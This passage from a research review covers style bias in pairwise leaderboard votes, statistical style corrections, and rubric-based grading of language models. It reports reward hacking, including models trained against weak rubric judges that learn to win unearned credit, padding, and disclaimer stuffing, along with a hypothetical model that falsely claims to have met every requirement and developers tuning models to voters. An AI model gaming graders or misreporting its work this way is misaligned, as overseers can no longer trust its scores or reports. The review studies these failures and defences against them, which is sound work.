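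In a trial run, the professors also took only about 45 seconds per comparison on average, so they were judging at normal speed and not checking the answers fully. These judgments don't show how often a professor would miss a wrong rule in a well-written answer. The professors who wrote the 40 questions had marked 24 as having a clear answer. Researchers could insert errors into answers to those 24 and compare how many the professors catch in 45 seconds with how many they catch given unlimited time.

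Salinas and colleagues found no strong relationship between how often a professor's own answers won and how well that professor recognized a strong answer from a colleague. They looked for one because, if AI answers were only superficially good, the best teachers might be quicker to see their flaws.

With only 16 professors, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ranking of professors comes from the same quick votes, so if those votes favored polish, the top-ranked professors may have been the most polished writers rather than the best judges of law.

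## Model rankings and statistical correction for style

Raters' preferences for style affect how models rank. Researchers usually correct for this by estimating the effect of style from the votes and subtracting it, which can move a model by dozens of places. But nobody has shown that the adjusted rankings are better guides to quality, because researchers can't tell from votes alone whether people like long answers or like what long answers tend to contain.

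A ranking can be right even when many of the judgments behind it are biased. When researchers turned five benchmarks with known answers into pairwise contests, the resulting rankings mostly matched rankings by accuracy, and correcting for style changed little. However, they left out models of nearly equal accuracy and did not test models tuned to win comparisons.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

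LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the correction that Arena uses. (LMSYS is the research group that ran the site at the time.) It adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ γ_k z_k),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z_k is the difference between their answers on style feature k, and γ_k is that feature's coefficient. A regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together from the votes. The four original features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

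Each difference is relative to the total:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation,

where f_A and f_B are the two answers' values for the feature. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

The coefficient for length depends on how the votes vary when the same two models meet on different prompts. If model A beats model B more often on prompts where A's answer is relatively long, the coefficient is positive. The adjusted strengths then predict which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting.

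In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and tone as features, using a language model to sort each answer's tone into five categories. The table shows each of their coefficients as the chance that an answer would win if it were one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
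| Length | +0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | +0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | +0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | +0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | −0.004 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | +0.029 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | +0.015 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 49.9% |

With a length coefficient of 0.238, one extra unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.238, or about 1.27. This equals a lead of about 41 points on Arena's scale, where a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning.

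The coefficients for formatting are small partly because formatting overlaps with length. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Tone seems to matter much more before any adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the negative answers do well because some users ask to be insulted. But these raw figures also reflect which models tend to write cheerfully and how long their answers are.

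### Models that moved

The 2024 adjustment left ChatGPT-4o in first place but changed the order below it. The table shows some of the ranks. Several models were tied for sixth before the adjustment because models shared a rank when their scores were too close to separate.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, unadjusted → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
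| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Length had the largest coefficient, but adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone. A model's shift depends on its own style as well as on the coefficient, so a small coefficient can still matter for a model that uses much less formatting than its rivals.

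When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment on another comparison site. The adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth, and adjusting for length alone produced the same drop. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. The site often received o3's answers without markdown, so part of the model's disadvantage came from how the site obtained them.

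### AlpacaEval and current practice

Arena's method has a forerunner in AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which still used the method in October 2025, describes a regression with three parts:

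P(model m beats baseline b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difficulty).

The first part is the difference in ability, and the last accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens as its input grows, so each further increase in length has less effect. A length lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and three give just over 0.99. To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the method sets the length part to zero and recalculates each model's chance of winning.

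Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, but AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model against the baseline. AlpacaEval can therefore adjust if extra words help one model's answers more than another's.

By October 2026, newer tests had partly replaced AlpacaEval. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Arena-Hard and WildBench as its LLM-judged tests of chat ability. For human votes, it used Arena's style adjustment, which has been the default on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. Arena, then called LMArena, also released its ranking code, including the style adjustment.

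The style adjustment is not the default on every leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases in votes from a new kind of battle, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. A separate leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs of how the work went, such as file downloads and retries, rather than votes alone.

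Style coefficients can vary a lot between groups of voters. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, and visitors then compared the assistants. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it before visitors compared the new versions.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
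|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Some of the variation is noise, since the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. But the coefficient for lists was clearly positive in both rounds and many times larger than Arena's. A small site that used Arena's coefficients might correct for the wrong features.

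### When better answers are longer

Adjusting for length removes real quality differences from the rankings if better models write longer answers for good reasons. Suppose raters care only about relevant warnings, such as one about taking ibuprofen with sertraline. Each extra warning is worth 0.5 points and adds one unit of length. Model A includes one more warning than model B on half the prompts and three more on the other half.

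| Prompts | A's extra warnings | A's extra length | A's lead | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 1 unit | 0.5 points | 62% |
| Other half | 3 | 3 units | 1.5 points | 82% |

Model A wins 72% of the votes overall, and deserves to. The regression, however, looks for a strength difference and a length coefficient that fit both rows:

(s_A − s_B) + 1γ = 0.5

(s_A − s_B) + 3γ = 1.5

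The only solution is γ = 0.5 and s_A − s_B = 0. The models therefore tie in the adjusted ranking, even though A gave the better answer every time and no rater cared about length.

If the extra sentences are instead filler that raters reward anyway, the votes and the adjusted ranking would be the same, but this time the adjusted ranking would be correct. Only a separate measure of quality or a controlled experiment can distinguish the two cases.

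In practice the loss would usually be partial. If A sometimes fitted a warning into the same number of words, the regression could credit some of its lead to the model. LMSYS acknowledged the problem from the start, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Some evidence suggests that length often accompanies quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared after the analysis accounted for human scores of the same answers. If the human scores also have a length bias, though, accounting for them would hide the same bias in the judges.

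Scale AI's adjustment for loading time raises a similar question about whether the correction also removes real differences in quality. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. Removing the effect of the wait seems reasonable, since waiting doesn't make an answer better. But the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on harder prompts, so some of the slower models' advantage probably came from better answers.

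Adjusting scores for style can change the result of a comparison. In a final round of direct comparisons in *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own assistant won 39 of 65 battles against the one that GPT-6 Astra had trained, and lost 18. With style adjustment, the two were level. A developer who wanted the assistant that people prefer would choose NVIDIA's, but these votes don't show which assistant is more capable, because NVIDIA's lead could have come from layout or content.

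### The French rankings

In a study of the French site compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjustment brings a ranking closer to measures of ability that don't depend on votes. They ranked 116 models without adjustment, with adjustment for formatting, and with further adjustment for length and language.

Adjusting for formatting changed the scores only slightly overall. The adjusted and unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.985 and ranked the two models in opposite order in 5.3% of battles. The full adjustment had a larger effect, moving 36 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

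The site's own leaderboard, which uses style adjustment by default, showed a similar pattern in July 2026. Turning the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that already expecting GPT-5.3 to be the better model is not independent evidence that these changes are improvements. The adjusted leaderboard still placed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

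According to the researchers, bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. The association for bold text was stable only in the sense that it remained clearly positive, including in all 14 subjects they examined, from politics to education. Its size depended on which other features the regression included. Varied vocabulary was associated with about 12% to 17% higher odds of winning across several ways of measuring it, but the association was much smaller among short answers.

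In their main test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks, including sets of science, mathematics and programming problems. The formatting-adjusted ranking correlated slightly less with all seven than the unadjusted ranking did. If formatting only introduced errors, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmark results. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 with adjustment for formatting and 0.64 with the full adjustment.

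This only weakly suggests over-correction. Each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the ranked models, and none of the differences for formatting was statistically clear. The Epoch index also lacked scores for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most on the live leaderboard. A model can also be good at hard mathematics without being good at answering everyday questions, which make up much of what people vote on.

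Other checks were equally inconclusive. Higher-rated models used more formatting, for example, but their ratings came from the same votes that may have favored formatting. The researchers therefore could not determine how much of the adjustment removes bias and how much removes real differences in quality, and they recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

### Contests with known answers

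Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, avoided the uncertainty about quality by using questions with known answers. They took five benchmarks, covering subjects such as graduate-level science, school mathematics and short factual questions. Where a benchmark was multiple-choice, they removed the options so that models had to write out an answer. For each benchmark, they then built two rankings of 10 to 27 models:

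- One ranking used accuracy, based on the known answers.
- The other used an LLM judge, which saw two answers without the key and chose the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into scores.

With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. They ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. Adjusting for length, headers, lists and bold text made little difference.

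The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the judge could answer only 4.9%. There the rankings disagreed on 20% of pairs, which is still far better than chance. When the same judge graded each answer separately, the disagreement rose to 38.2%. On average across the benchmarks, separate grading was about as good as comparison, and it was slightly better with the strongest judge. Comparison therefore seems to help mainly weak judges, though one of the four weak judges did better when it graded separately.

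The agreement with accuracy is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. Yet the ranking Remeli and Hardt built from those comparisons alone differed from the accuracy ranking on only 16% of pairs.

Part of the explanation is a fault they call *echo*, in which a model doesn't stop after giving its final answer. It may keep repeating the answer, or write and answer new questions. To test whether echo affected the verdicts, they took 500 pairs of answers without it, added three more copies of the question and answer to one side, and asked OpenAI's o3 to judge again. o3 originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it.

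Those figures come from pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. When exactly one answer was right, echo had no clear effect. With only 108 such pairs, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the judge evidently relied much less on echo when it could identify the correct answer.

### How rankings survive biased votes

A visible cue, such as the absence of echo, can improve a model ranking if stronger models display it more often, even when it leads a judge to reject a correct answer. In one of the benchmarks, echo appeared in 97.8% of answers by Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, and in none by GPT-4o. Over thousands of comparisons, judges who avoid echo will favor GPT-4o, which is also the more accurate model.

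A cue that all models display equally often does little harm either, because it helps each model about as often as it hurts. Even a cue that favors the weaker model doesn't change the ranking if the quality gap is large enough. With Arena's coefficient for length, a model whose answers are one unit longer than its rival's gains about 41 points. A rival that would otherwise lead by 100 points still leads by 59, but one that would lead by only 20 falls behind by 21.

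Models with similar accuracy are therefore most at risk, and Remeli and Hardt removed many of them. When two models were within one percentage point in accuracy, the researchers kept only one, so that each difference in rank would reflect a meaningful difference in accuracy. Restoring the excluded models on one benchmark barely lowered overall agreement. But overall agreement depends mostly on pairs that are far apart, so it can stay high even when many neighboring models are in the wrong order.

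The top models on a leaderboard often have nearly equal scores. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the smallest set of changes that would alter the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes. Reversing three votes was enough, as was deleting five. They chose those votes for their influence, and changing votes at random had almost no effect on the ranking as a whole. A consistent preference for style is not random, however, and could decide which of two nearly equal models comes first.

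Rankings also become less reliable when developers train models to display the cue. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone and style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem, in which some companies tested models privately on Arena and had much more of its data than others, making it easier for them to tailor models to its voters.

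A cue stops predicting quality once developers tune models for it. Echo was informative because weaker models tended to produce it, but a developer could train a weak model to stop cleanly without making it more accurate. Similarly, when Tripathi and colleagues made the weakest models' answers more assertive, rankings based on pairwise comparisons changed substantially.

Training on votes can also change a model's style even when no one intends to exploit a cue. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then trained its assistant further on the votes it had received, and the assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The assistant's style-adjusted score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's assistant to 35 points below. Some of this gain was probably real improvement, because 61 tokens leaves little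 room for a useful answer. But an adjustment built around ordinary differences in length may not fully account for such a large change in length. Across the ten assistants, gains in human ratings were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks.

Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, which seems to contradict the five-benchmark study. The difference may come from what the judges were asked to do. Remeli and Hardt asked judges which answer was more likely to be correct, and checked the resulting ranking against accuracy on the same questions. A judge asked for a general preference between two chat answers has less reason to look for errors, and its preferences may have little to do with how the models perform on a separate test of knowledge. Remeli and Hardt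 leave open whether their result extends to open-ended questions.

Style adjustment only partly protects against tuned models, because it corrects only for measured features. A model trained to claim that it had met every requirement would keep nearly all of its advantage under Arena's formula, which would count the claim only as a few extra tokens.

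## Scoring against a rubric instead of comparing

A rubric makes a judge look for particular qualities, whether or not they are easy to spot. In the medicine example, an item for the drug interaction could be enough to put response B ahead, if someone thinks to include it. A rubric reduces legibility bias when its author knows what a good response needs and the judge can check for it reliably. If the author leaves out something important, or mostly rewards responses for including things, the bias comes from the choice of criteria instead of the judge's attention.

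Rubrics have not clearly outperformed comparison. In a study of legal work, 51 lawyers ranked responses much closer to the intended order of quality when they compared them than when they scored them on expert rubrics, although about two-thirds of their preference was associated with length. In a training experiment, LLM judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used rubrics, but the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

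### How a rubric produces a score

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every prompt from rubrics written for a particular prompt. Experts write some of the prompt-specific rubrics. For example, physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that several researchers use as a test. Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria from the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer or a pair of better and worse responses.

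An LLM judge then decides whether the response meets each criterion, usually giving all its yes-or-no verdicts in one call. If g_k is 1 when the response meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the score is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, which describe faults and have negative weights. A response then earns |w_k| by avoiding the fault:

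R = [Σ w_k g_k + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|,

where the first sum covers the positive criteria, the second covers the negative ones, and the last covers both. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a doctor and a layperson each write a five-item rubric for the question about ibuprofen. They agree on four items, but only the doctor thinks of the interaction with sertraline. The layperson's fifth item is a disclaimer.

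| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Doctor's weight | Layperson's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | No | Yes | 5 | – |
| Gives a dose | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Says whether to take it with food | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Notes that the advice may not fit the user's case | Yes | No | – | 1 |
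| **Score with the doctor's rubric** | **0.40** | **0.70** | | |
| **Score with the layperson's rubric** | **0.83** | **0.33** | | |

With the doctor's rubric, even a judge who has never heard of the interaction can see that B mentions it and A doesn't. In the noticing model, the rubric item brings p_k, the chance of noticing the difference, close to 1. The rubric also fixes the weight of that difference in advance, so an attractive layout can't reduce that weight.

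The layperson's rubric has the opposite effect because it lowers p_k to 0 for everything not on the list. A pharmacist who followed it strictly would have to score A higher, despite knowing that A is dangerous. Response A even earns a point for its stock phrase, "I can't be certain about your case, but".

The layperson could have written a general item, such as "Warns about any dangerous drug interactions", but a judge would need to know the interactions to apply it, which the doctor's specific item didn't require.

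### Judging criteria together or separately

A judge who likes a response overall may score it higher on every criterion. Education researchers call this a halo effect, and it could let a tidy list raise a response's accuracy score. Judging each criterion in a separate call might seem to prevent this effect.

*PRIMEAPE* tested this with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, people chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges did the same, either giving all five verdicts in one call or making a separate call for each. Macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights A, B and ties equally, measured how well the judges agreed with people.

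Separating the criteria lowered agreement by an average of 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts. It lowered agreement by 3.0 points when they explained their reasons first, and every judge did worse. The judges' explanations were about twice as long in the separate calls, but the extra reasoning didn't bring their verdicts closer to people's.

Asking about a single quality did not remove the influence of length either. The judges chose the longer response more often than people did, by 6.5 percentage points on naturalness and 1.4 points on relevance. The researchers note that length and content varied together, so the gap may not be entirely due to length.

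These were pairwise verdicts on broad qualities, so the result might not apply to a specific item about bleeding. But Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with medical rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where having LLM judges grade each item in isolation changed their agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. So when separate ratings improved LLM judges' assessments of accuracy in Wu and Aji's study, the benefit may have come simply from asking about accuracy.

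### Lawyers with and without rubrics

*JudgmentBench* is unusual because the same pool of experts both compared responses and scored them on rubrics. Its 30 tasks come from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to represent work at large law firms. One task is to draft counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another is to find the contract provisions that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for invented or irrelevant material.

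Legal work has no answer key, and who wins a case is a poor guide to who wrote the better brief. The researchers therefore created differences in quality on purpose. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 "excellent", 50 "good" and 50 "intermediate" responses to each task. The prompt applied the chosen level to six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

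| Measure | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the higher-level response won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Neighboring levels in the right order, after pooling | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first two rows differ so much because the rank correlation pools many lawyers' judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons between any two levels. If each lawyer independently had a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of the 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. A correlation of 0.908 therefore doesn't mean a single lawyer's choice is reliable. Pooling helps rubric scores less, because adding more scores only brings the average closer to the order the rubric tends to produce, which may not be the intended one.

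The rubrics often failed to distinguish the levels. When the researchers compared responses from two levels on one criterion, both received the same points about three-quarters of the time. When they compared an excellent response with an intermediate one, the excellent response earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

These particular rubrics may be at fault. The researchers checked 84 items from five of them and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, usually completeness. A response with deeper analysis could easily score no higher than a shallow one that covered the same points. A rubric designed around the six qualities might have done better.

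Comparing also worked better than rubric scoring for all eight LLM judges in the study. GPT-5.4 favored the higher level 59.9% of the time when it compared responses and 42.7% when it used the rubric. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0% and 46.5%.

### How much of the lawyers' preference went with length

The higher-level response was almost always the longer one. To separate quality from length, the researchers kept each excellent response and had Claude rewrite its lower-level rival to be longer. If the excellent response had w_E words and its rival had w_B, the new target was

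T = 2w_E − w_B.

An excellent response of 1,500 words that had been paired with one of 1,000 words would now be paired with one of 2,000, so the length gap would stay the same size but change direction. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 such comparisons on pairs they had judged before. The excellent response won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

The researchers interpret the drop with a simple model. Let L be the part of the preference that goes with length, and Q the part that goes with everything else:

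before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. The original advantage over chance was 0.203, so about 66% of it was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%). The model implies that the excellent response would have won 57.0% of the time if both responses had been equally long.

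The researchers caution that this figure does not measure bias. Good legal writing often covers edge cases and subtle distinctions, which take up space. If the rewriting also improved the lower-level responses, some of the lawyers who changed their minds were right to do so. The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

Even so, the result weakens the case for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may have been so quick partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length. The lawyers never scored the rewritten responses with rubrics, so we can't conclude that rubrics would have been fairer. A rubric that mostly rewards completeness might also have favored the longer rewrites.

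Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed least often with the intended order. They chose the higher-level response in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for lawyers with four to seven years. Perhaps experience makes lawyers less impressed by length, but the senior group had only seven people, and individual lawyers varied widely.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Rubrics matter most in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what scores well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o mini, provided the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, provided it in others. As a check, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

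Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted a mark as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel | Incorrect share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
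| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The increases are more informative than the levels because a judge that makes random mistakes will mark some criteria as newly met even if the responses haven't changed, which puts the share above zero without any exploitation. But random mistakes don't explain why the share rose with the weak judge. The model was apparently learning to write responses that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited.

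Scores on HealthBench, which involved neither training judge, support this. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the one trained with the stronger judge had reached 0.316. The panel is also made up of language models, but its unanimous rejections matched experts' verdicts about as well as its individual members' rejections did.

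Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types. The examples here apply them to the medicine question:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The item requires a bleeding warning and a safer alternative, and the judge accepts a response that has only the alternative.
- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The response tells the user to "check your other medicines", and the judge credits it with a warning about sertraline.
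- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response mentions an upset stomach, and the judge accepts this as a warning about bleeding in the stomach.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total for both. In each type, the response contains something that resembles the required content, and the judge doesn't check closely enough to notice the difference. The perfect scores that Wang, Shi and colleagues found for responses that merely claimed to be complete are an extreme case of the same weakness.

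### Points for including things

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still favor the worse response. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the responses without rubrics.

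In the second test, the panel also rated both responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model was more complete and worse at everything else. Its responses had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

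The judges in the second test had some criteria. Their prompt listed the qualities in the table, including conciseness, and instructed them to count false claims and to score a response with many items and several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions probably account for part of the reversal. They also show that judges comparing two responses don't have to reward length if they know what to look for.

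Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or other faults accounted for 8.6%. The table shows how much of each kind the model satisfied before and after training.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
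|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style, such as clear language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Being free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers improved the most. A typical item gives credit if the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A model can satisfy this with one sentence that fits almost any medical question. The advice is sometimes useful, as in response B, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, even as disclaimers improved.

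The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts that a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, padded or misleading. The formula makes it worse because an item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" is scored yes or no, so a response loses the same number of points for one false claim as for ten. Before training, responses were already losing more than 60% of the weight for being free of errors. For many responses, another false claim would not have lowered the score on that item, while another fact could still earn points.

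The link between presence-based criteria and lower quality is a correlation. As the model satisfied more of these criteria on a given prompt, its responses also became longer and contained more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to these criteria, which suggests that the model made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

Much of a rubric score also depends on choosing the facts that the rubric's author listed. Before any training, the medical model scored 0.25 with the panel when it was given only the question, and 0.75 when it was also given the rubric. It could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but often left it out when it wasn't given the rubric. A model without the rubric can improve its odds of covering the listed facts by mentioning more facts overall.

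### Dropping criteria at random

If a model can rely on the same criteria at every step, it can settle into a shortcut that satisfies them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All the responses to one prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable:

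R = Σ m_k w_k g_k / Σ m_k w_k,

where m_k is 1 if criterion k stays in for that step and 0 if it doesn't. A template that satisfies one generic item, such as "well-organized", then earns its reward only some of the time. A response that is better in many ways does well whichever criteria remain.

The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses to separate test questions. Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first, then diverged. On difficult HealthBench questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%, while its score from Claude peaked at 31.2%, then declined. Late in training, its responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

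The table gives Claude's scores for the same model, averaged over the last third of training.

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench, difficult questions | ResearchQA, a set of research questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Gains for the smaller models were less consistent, and each setting had only one training run.

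Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on whatever the model is learning to exploit.

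Dropout can't add a missing criterion. Every random subset of the layperson's rubric leaves out the drug interaction, so response A would keep its advantage in most of them.

Developers can also limit the damage by stopping training before quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how likely their model was, without a rubric, to produce the responses it wrote when given one. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, peaked within 100 training steps of their peak, and required no second judge. The weak judge's score kept rising after quality had begun to fall, so it didn't show when to stop.

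### Attacking a rubric before using it

A better way to find a missing criterion is to look for a bad response that the rubric fails to catch. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with a method called RubricArmor:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker model writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious flaw.
3. One judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and another confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
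4. A repair model revises the rubric.
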